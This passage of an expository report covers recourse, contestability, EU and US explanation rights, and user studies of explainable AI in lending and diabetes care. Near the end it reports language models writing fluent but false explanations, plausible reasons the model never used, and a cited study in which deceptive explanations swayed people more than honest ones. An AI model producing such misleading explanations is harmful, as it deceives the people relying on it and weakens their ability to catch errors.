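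All this depends on the equation being right for Ana. The lender's four records fit a line with the same slope, but the lender cannot tell from them whether higher pay leads people to borrow more or a third factor, such as living in an expensive city, raises both.

Some changes would satisfy the formula without making Ana a safer borrower. She could move 10 of her debt to a relative who doesn't appear in the lender's records, which would raise her score to 25, but she would be just as likely to default. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, expect recourse to result in the borrower repaying the loan as well as the lender approving it.

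### People for whom no change works

With a weighted sum like the lender's, an analyst can easily check whether a person has any recourse. The analyst sets every feature the person can change to the best value they can reach, then recalculates the score.

A retired applicant has a fixed pension of 20, a debt of 5 and no job, which gives a score of 15, the same as Ana's. The applicant can change nothing but the debt, and paying it all off would raise the score only to 20. An ordinary counterfactual search would find two valid answers, an income of 30 or two years in a job, but the applicant could achieve neither. The honest explanation is a semifactual: "Even if you had no debts, we would have refused you."

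Under this formula, anyone with a fixed income below 25 and no job has no recourse, however little they owe. The lender could run the same check on all its test cases before using the model. If most people without recourse were retired, the lender would have found a possible case of age discrimination, even though the model does not take age as an input. Advice can't help these applicants, so they can change the decision only by contesting it.

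### Promises and model updates

Recourse takes time, and the lender may change its model before Ana returns. Suppose the lender told her that an income of 50 would be enough, and she took a year to reach it. If the lender had since adopted the retrained formula used to test the stability of counterfactuals, she would score 20 and be refused again. The explanation was correct for the old model, but Ana reasonably took it as a promise.

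Huang and Grote describe an argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that recourse matters because people can plan their lives only if society works in a regular and understandable way. An unannounced update to the model undermines such planning. The lender could give a date until which its advice holds, or recommend a change that leaves some margin. An income of 50 and a debt of 20 would pass under both formulas, but Ana would have to change more than the current model requires. If the lender honours old advice indefinitely, it may lend to her despite good evidence from the new model that she would struggle to repay.

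Recourse can itself lead to model updates. If many applicants hid their debts with relatives, borrowers with low recorded debts would start to default more often, and a model retrained on their records would treat low debt as weaker evidence that an applicant will repay. Applicants who had really paid off their debts would then benefit less from having done so.

### What makes a decision wrong?

To show that a refusal was wrong, Ana needs a standard for a correct decision. Freiesleben and colleagues take theirs from the lender's own aims. They define three decisions:

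- the normatively correct decision: approve if the applicant would in fact repay
- the epistemically correct decision: approve if the true probability of repayment, for people with the applicant's features, is above the lender's threshold
- the actual decision: approve if the model's estimate of that probability, using the features on record, is above the threshold.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the one that would be right given the person's true outcome, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the one that would be right given the true probability of that outcome. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 70% of people with Ana's features would repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct, but it is normatively wrong if she is one of the 70%. Nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never got, so most challenges have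 to concern the probability.

These definitions do not cover every complaint. Ana might think that 80% is too strict, or that the lender should not use a particular feature. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such ethical challenges but do not address them.

### Why explanations point only to errors nearby

People often judge an explanation by common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examined what follows when an explanation conflicts with one of three common-sense rules, assuming the rule is correct.

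| Common-sense rule | Explanation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | A tiny change alters the decision |
| More of a good thing should not lower the estimate | LIME | The feature's weight has the wrong sign |
| Certain facts are enough to settle the decision | Anchors | The model treats other facts as enough for the opposite decision |

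Their example of the first two conflicts comes from a decision tree trained on 800 German credit records and tested on another 200. The tree refused someone who had asked for 1,344 and would have approved a request for 1,382. A larger loan is normally harder to repay, so at least one of these decisions must be wrong. But the lender could reply that it should have refused both. (The tree was a poor model in any case. It was right about 68% of test cases, and approving everyone would have been right about 70%.)

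They also constructed a case where the right answer is known. The only feature, x, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. The approval threshold is 50%. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of everyone above 0.5.

- Someone at 0.2 gets a refusal but would get approval at 0.26. This looks arbitrary, and there is an error, but it is at 0.26. The refusal at 0.2 is correct.
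- Someone at 0.6 gets approval. LIME gives x a weight of −2, although a higher x should help. The model's estimate is wrong (0.8 instead of 0.6), but the approval is correct, as are all decisions for people within 0.1.

Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each conflict shows an error somewhere in the person's neighbourhood. For counterfactuals and Anchors, the error is a wrong decision, but for LIME it may be only a wrong estimate that changes no decision. Most models have errors somewhere, so a conflict is a weak reason to overturn a particular result.

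The rule about similar people is even weaker than this suggests, because any threshold can give nearly identical people different decisions. The lender would refuse Ana at an income of 49.9 and approve her at 50, and even a perfect model with a threshold would produce pairs like this.

The argument about Anchors is less convincing. In the constructed example, the common-sense rule is that everyone below 0.5 should be refused, but the person is at 0.55, so the rule doesn't apply to them. If Ana met a condition that was enough to justify approval, her refusal would be wrong, and she could show this without an anchor. Her difficulty would be proving that the condition was enough.

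### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The first is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person. They prove this bound for a model chosen at random from those that the lender's training process could have produced:

probability that the model is wrong about Ana ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

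Suppose the lender trains 20 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. Fourteen refuse Ana and six approve her, so at least six of the 20 (30%) are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct.

The 30% figure applies to a model picked before anyone has seen its answer, so it isn't the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, all 14 models that refused her were right. The disagreement does show that her result depended on a choice the lender cannot defend. This is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it doesn't establish that she should get the loan. Even if all 20 models had agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, because models trained on the same faulty records can share the same error.

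The lender could also dispute which models count as equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues include only models from the same selection process, because that process reflects the developers' knowledge of the subject. The second lending formula, which ignores debt and would approve Ana, fits the past records perfectly. But the lender could argue that its process always selects the formula with debt, and that debt obviously affects repayment.

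Wrong feature values are the second kind of evidence, and probably the easiest to use. If Ana can prove that her debt is 15, not 25, her score becomes 25 and the lender should approve her. If her true debt is 20, the record is still wrong, but her score is only 20 and the refusal stands. The argument assumes that the model is correct, which a lender can hardly deny while relying on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them try a limited number of alternative values.

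The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. Ana might have a guarantor, or a signed contract for a better-paid job. The refusal could be correct for people with her three recorded features but wrong for her given this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

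That proof works for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose 85 of 100 similar applicants would repay. A lender with an 80% threshold approves all 100 and makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom 35 would. The lender now refuses the second group and makes 35 mistakes. But an 80% threshold makes sense only if one default costs as much as turning away four good borrowers. If each default therefore counts as four, the lender's losses fall from 60 to 35. The principle holds for the total cost of mistakes, but not always for their number.

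Real applicants would also choose what to send, and few would volunteer information that hurts their case. The lender has to allow for this when it weighs the evidence.

### What counterfactuals can do for a challenge

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactual explanations, partly because they set a lower standard. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review. A nearby error might sometimes meet this standard, even if it could never overturn the decision.

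Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out. Counterfactuals are most useful here, because a statement such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to demand a review without further evidence. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to use such a counterfactual even if a smaller change would also alter the result.

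Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. Changing a candidate's race or sex alone might make no difference, while changing both would lead to an interview. Checking every combination of three such features takes at least seven queries, and ten features take at least 1,023. Changing only race also does not reveal discrimination through a substitute for it, such as a postcode.

Even the right counterfactual is sometimes not enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still need to show that his condition had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.

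Another of Huang and Grote's examples is less successful. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that can lead to too much iron, so the usual worry about low iron in vegan diets doesn't apply to him. Huang and Grote think he could use this to challenge the prediction. But thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may be right even if the reason is wrong. This supports the warning by Freiesleben and colleagues that a fault in a model's pattern doesn't necessarily mean its decision is faulty. The counterfactual still helps Yaojun, because he can see from it which medical evidence to send.

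Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect clerical errors. A mortgage applicant might notice that the lender has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio if the explanation happens to mention that ratio, but showing her the record would be simpler.

Huang and Grote mainly propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test several, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. This is close to the limited access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. It gives the lender less opportunity to select convenient explanations, but it also reveals more about the model. If Ana knew that the lender used a weighted sum, she could work out the whole formula from her own score and three further queries, each changing one feature. The lender would reveal much less by answering only "approved" or "refused". Case workers also cost money,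 and they leave open how much expense is reasonable.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

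The leading judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it provided suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

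The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, even if the system was complex. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and it had to show her which of her personal data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The court also remarked that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Counterfactual explanations fit this description well, as do curves that show how one person's prediction changes with one feature. A Shapley value doesn't provide this information, as the zero for Ana's income showed. The remark does not oblige companies to use counterfactuals, and a single counterfactual might not be enough, because it can leave out data that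 the company used.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter too. A surrogate that omits debt may be easy to read and match most of the lender's decisions, but it would give Ana a false account of which data affected the decision.

The right to check that personal data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15, so an explanation does not replace a copy of the record. A company cannot refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

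Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three of their kinds of evidence. The case for access to recorded data is strong, and the right to express a point of view supports the submission of new evidence. Their case for predictive multiplicity is weaker because the judgment concerns the procedure a company applied and contains no mention of other models it could have used. For this, they rely on a passage in the GDPR's preamble about minimising the risk of errors.

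### Newer rights in consumer credit and AI law

EU countries have had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Ana would rely on the national law that puts it into effect. Article 18, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the model's result. The applicant can request:

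- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- an opportunity to express a point of view
- a review of the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an application after an automated assessment must also tell the applicant that the assessment was automated and how to contest it. If the refusal relied on a credit database, Article 19 requires the lender to name the database and give the result and the categories of data.

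Covering all of this takes more than one family of methods. Counterfactuals or influence scores could explain the effect on the decision. Explaining the risks seems to require performance figures, such as how often the model rejects people who would have repaid. The directive also requires relevant and accurate information about applicants, which a data profile can help to check. The directive affects recourse too, because a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. A promise to approve Ana once she earns 50 would therefore have to depend on a new assessment.

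Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it probably matters more for hiring than for consumer credit. Explaining the system's role may need ordinary documentation of who decided what, while influence scores or counterfactuals could provide the main elements.

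The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the general application date is still 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, will not apply to the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among these uses. The delayed sections contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so although Article 86 is formally in force, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before December 2027.

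In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Under the long-standing official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders can choose these reasons from a credit score in several ways. One, a form of feature influence, is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. With the four past applicants as the comparison group, this method gives the same figures as Ana's Shapley values, so her notice would list debt and time in the job. She would learn which parts of her record to check, but not that a higher income would have been enough for approval.

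## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A lender can send Ana a notice that satisfies the law but leaves her unsure what to do next. Explanations also go to the lender's staff. Unlike Ana, a loan officer who sees the model's score before making the final decision needs to know when to overrule it.

### What counts as helping

Researchers measure several outcomes. The table shows how a study could measure each one at the lender.

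| Outcome | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ana rates how clear or useful the explanation is |
| Trust | The officer rates how willing they are to rely on the model |
| Predicting the model | Ana or the officer predicts the model's decision about a new applicant |
| Catching errors | The officer overrules the model when it is wrong and follows it when it is right |
| Better decisions | The officer approves more people who repay and fewer who default |

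An explanation can succeed on one of these and fail on another. An officer who knows the lender's formula can predict every score but can't tell from the formula which of the 200 test borrowers the model gets wrong. People's ratings of their own understanding are also a poor guide. The data scientists, for example, rated their understanding highly but missed most of the faults planted in their plots.

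*Features of Explainability* (2022) compares counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which name a feature that helped to produce the result. Participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy, but predicted the system's decisions only slightly better with them. In a survey of about 200 people, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that satisfaction was most closely related to whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to work. Ana could therefore be pleased with advice that looks achievable and still not understand the model.

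### Diabetes dashboards

Bhattacharya, whose textbook sorts methods into four families, later worked with colleagues to test several of them on health workers and patients. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard that predicts a patient's risk of diabetes. The dashboard shows the patient's measurements beside those of other patients, the main risk factors according to SHAP, and counterfactual recommendations from DiCE. The team interviewed 11 health workers about a mock-up, then tested a working version online with 45 health workers and 51 people with diabetes. The table shows how many gave correct answers.

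| Task | Health workers | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a patient's risk and whether it is improving | 91% | 76% |
| Suggest ways to reduce the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the predicted risk is high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a patient with recommended values and other patients | 73% | 65% |

About 98% of the health workers rated the summary of the patient's data very or somewhat easy to understand, but more than a quarter failed the comparison task it was meant to support. Those who answered wrongly had mostly looked up patients one by one in another part of the dashboard, without realising that the summary contained the answer.

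The correct answers also do not necessarily mean that the explanations helped. When suggesting ways to reduce the risk, 31% of the health workers and 43% of the patients gave a correct answer without an adequate justification. In the earlier interviews, most health workers had relied on what they already knew about diabetes. Everyone saw the whole dashboard, so the study did not measure how well people would have done without explanations.

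A second project, *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), gave health workers the harder task of improving the model. It randomly assigned participants to one of three dashboards for a diabetes model trained on the records of 768 women. The data-centric dashboard described the training data, including its quality and unusual values. The model-centric dashboard showed SHAP rankings and decision rules from a surrogate model. The third combined both.

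Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy by changing its training data. They could remove features, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or accept automatic corrections, and the software retrained the model after each change. The results cover 70 people:

| Measure | Data-centric | Model-centric | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who improved the model | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
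| Manual changes that improved it | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic corrections that improved it | 43% | 34% | 59% |

The combined group's models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group. The difference between the data-centric and model-centric groups was not significant. (The first two percentages fit groups of 27 and 25 people, while the published table of participants lists 25 and 27, so it probably has these two sizes the wrong way round.)

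The combined group also reported a significantly higher workload. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, how well they thought they understood the system, or their scores on a test of their understanding. People can therefore get better results from a system without measurably understanding it better, although the study could have missed moderate differences because the groups were so small.

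Interviews with another 30 health workers, ten for each version, suggest why the rankings of features were not enough. Sixteen of the 30 thought model-centric explanations were insufficient on their own. They already had views about which measurements matter in diabetes, and they couldn't tell from a ranking what to fix. One said of a successful change, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Fourteen said the data-centric explanations helped them understand the system after a change.

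There are three reasons for caution about the figure of 88.8%. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any type of explanation was better than none. Participants also saw the model's accuracy on the same test cases after every attempt, so some may have found changes that happened to suit those cases. Finally, the researchers excluded 22 of the 92 people they recruited, who did not finish the questions or tasks. If the three groups started at about the same size, the combined group lost about 13 people, far more than the others, and those who stayed may have been more capable or more patient.

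In a follow-up study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 health workers the combined explanations and varied only how they could change the data. Of those with manual control, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% of those who could only choose automatic corrections. Trust changed by about the same amount in both groups.

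### Do people make better decisions?

The largest body of evidence concerns people in the loan officer's position. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between options and the researchers knew the right answer. People who received an AI prediction and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, so a typical person with both would outperform about 70% of those working alone.

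Most of that gain came from the prediction. To find the effect of the explanation, Haag compared people who received both with people who received only the prediction, using data from 7,706 participants:

| Explanations or studies | Effect of adding explanations, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature influence | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
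| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.09 means that a typical person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people who saw only the prediction. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the largest gains came from the least reliable studies. Without those studies, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

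The differences between explanation types were not significant, so the result for counterfactuals doesn't show that they are worse than influence scores. The result may partly reflect the task. A loan officer has to judge whether an applicant will repay, and "an income of 50 would have changed the result" is not much help with that. Haag left out studies where people had to predict the model's output, a task closer to what a counterfactual describes.

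Those studies have also had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews earlier work, including one experiment in which counterfactuals helped people predict an app's outputs better than causal explanations or no explanation, and another in which neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's predictions on test cases. The form of the counterfactual could matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) asked people to estimate house prices with no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or counterfactuals that gave a range, and reports benefits from the ranges. Ana, for example, would learn more about the model from the range "any income of 50 or more" than from the single value 50.

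Medical studies often sound more positive, partly because some don't test explanations separately from the AI's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and higher trust in 24 of 33 assessments. In one of these studies, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians received AI assistance that included heat maps, but this gain combines the effect of the heat maps with that of the AI's diagnosis. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that explanations brought no improvement over the AI's advice alone. Combining independent judgements from people and the AI raised accuracy by three percentage points.

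### Following advice that is wrong

An explanation can improve decisions without helping anyone to spot a mistake. For a choice between two options:

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of the model's predictions that are right, a is the share of right predictions that the person follows, and b is the share of wrong predictions that the person follows. The lender's model was right about 78% of its test cases. Suppose an officer usually follows it but sometimes overrules it:

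| What the officer sees | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 80% | 60% | 71.2% |
| Explanation that makes every prediction more convincing | 90% | 70% | 76.8% |
| Explanation that exposes some errors | 80% | 40% | 75.6% |

The convincing explanation leads to more correct decisions, although the officer also accepts more of the model's mistakes. An officer who simply followed every prediction would be right even more often, in 78% of cases. If the officer is there to protect people like Ana from the model's errors, a study has to report how often participants follow wrong predictions as well as how often they are right overall.

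Recent experiments that test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors often find no improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in plain language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, although the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. When the AI was wrong, participants correctly overruled it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%.

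Other studies suggest that explanations can make people rely more on wrong predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw GPT-4o's explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

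The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Further analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive style increased reliance less than the neutral one and slowed people down, perhaps because its exaggeration put them off.

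Better understanding doesn't always prevent over-reliance on AI. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) links over-reliance to people's impressions that they understood the system, that its explanations were useful and that they could trust it. But people who scored higher on a test of their knowledge about the features made better decisions with the AI, so actual knowledge may affect people differently from the feeling of being informed.

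Some explanations help people to reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they were given explanations. The students who saw LIME highlight snow in pictures of wolves also lost confidence in the classifier, which was using the snow to identify wolves.

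The likely difference is whether the explanation contains something the person can recognise as wrong. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, and a radiologist can see when a heat map highlights the wrong part of a scan. An officer who reads that Ana's debt lowered her score by 10 points has no such clue, because the statement is equally plausible whether or not she would have repaid. The review also found over-reliance in some studies when explanations were very reassuring or people were short of time.

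How much explanations help also depends on how well people do without them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. According to *Beyond AI advice*, people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so they had a lot to gain from any useful hint. Some of the gain in accuracy could have come from people following the more accurate AI more often.

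### Language models as writers of explanations

Developers increasingly use language models to turn scores and counterfactuals into stories in ordinary prose. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found these stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. People given the SHAP stories also tended to do much better on a test of how well they understood the model's reasoning, but the stories did not affect whether their own decisions agreed with the model's.

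A story based on SHAP also has SHAP's limits. If a language model receives a contribution of 0 for Ana's income, it could easily write the clear, friendly but false sentence "your income did not affect the decision".

The language model can also make mistakes. In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) asked language models to explain what had changed between a record and its counterfactual. The records came from two datasets, one on incomes and one on Titanic passengers. Each answer had to list the changed features with their old and new values, which software could check. Fifteen people also rated the explanations.

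| Writer | Every value right, incomes | Every value right, Titanic | Overall clarity, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model (32 billion parameters) | 86.5% | 59.0% | 4.4 |
| Small model trained on the large one's answers | 48.5% | 74.0% | 3.0 |
| Small model's three drafts, merged by a second trained model | 98.0% | 78.0% | 4.4 |

Clear writing was not a reliable sign of accuracy. The large model got at least one value wrong in 13.5% of its answers about incomes and 41% of those about the Titanic, yet readers rated it as clear as the more accurate pair of models. On the Titanic data, it made more errors than the small model that readers found much less clear. Giorgi and colleagues don't break the clarity ratings down by dataset, and they didn't test whether readers noticed the errors.

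The automatic check also covers only the list of values. One draft attributed a change in predicted income partly to age, which had not changed, and the second model caught the mistake. The final version added that being married brings financial stability, which may be true of people but played no part in the decision tree's prediction. Ana would find such reasons especially hard to question because they sound like common sense.

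Language models also explain their own outputs, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Its predictions were wrong for 24 to 28% of the people in the income data and 31 to 33% of the students, depending on the requested style of explanation, but it wrote a fluent explanation every time. It was instructed to answer before explaining, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. Predictions for two of the 58 people in the income data and three of the 58 students differed between styles, although random variation could account for so few differences.

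These percentages measure wrong predictions. An explanation of a correct prediction can also be false if it gives reasons the model did not use. This is much harder to check because nobody has a formula for GPT-4o to compare the explanation with. Readers may not allow for either problem. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when it explained its answers, and another study in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

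### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a technique, and 128 of those 253, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with human participants. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a search for particular terms can miss studies. Some of the papers may also concern mathematics or debugging and not be meant to help ordinary users. Even so, a claim that a method makes a model understandable usually rests on the developers' judgement.

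Zhong (2026) makes the same point in principle in *GFGE*, arguing that making information about a model visible does not guarantee that anyone understands it, so researchers have to observe people to find out. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in their health care editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable. Some researchers doubt that explanations are the right safeguard. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites an argument that rigorous testing of medical models would more directly achieve what people want from explanations.

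To measure what an explanation adds, a study needs a group that sees the prediction without the explanation. Haag also recommends measuring decision time and learning, and found that many studies did not properly describe how they assigned people to groups. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first testing a few people without explanations, so that designers can choose information that these people lack.

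Researchers studying recourse also need to ask people how much effort a change would take. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that a model's designer and its users may disagree about this. After a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, it recommends measuring the effort separately for each person. A distance based on past applicants, like the one that made a higher income Ana's nearest change, cannot measure these individual differences.

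Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers are trying to replace the participants with language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tells a model to act as a participant, then checks whether, like people, it does best with counterfactuals, next best with causal explanations and worst with neither. This could help researchers discard poor designs early, but they would still need human results to know whether the simulation was right. A language model may also easily understand a table of numbers that would confuse Ana.
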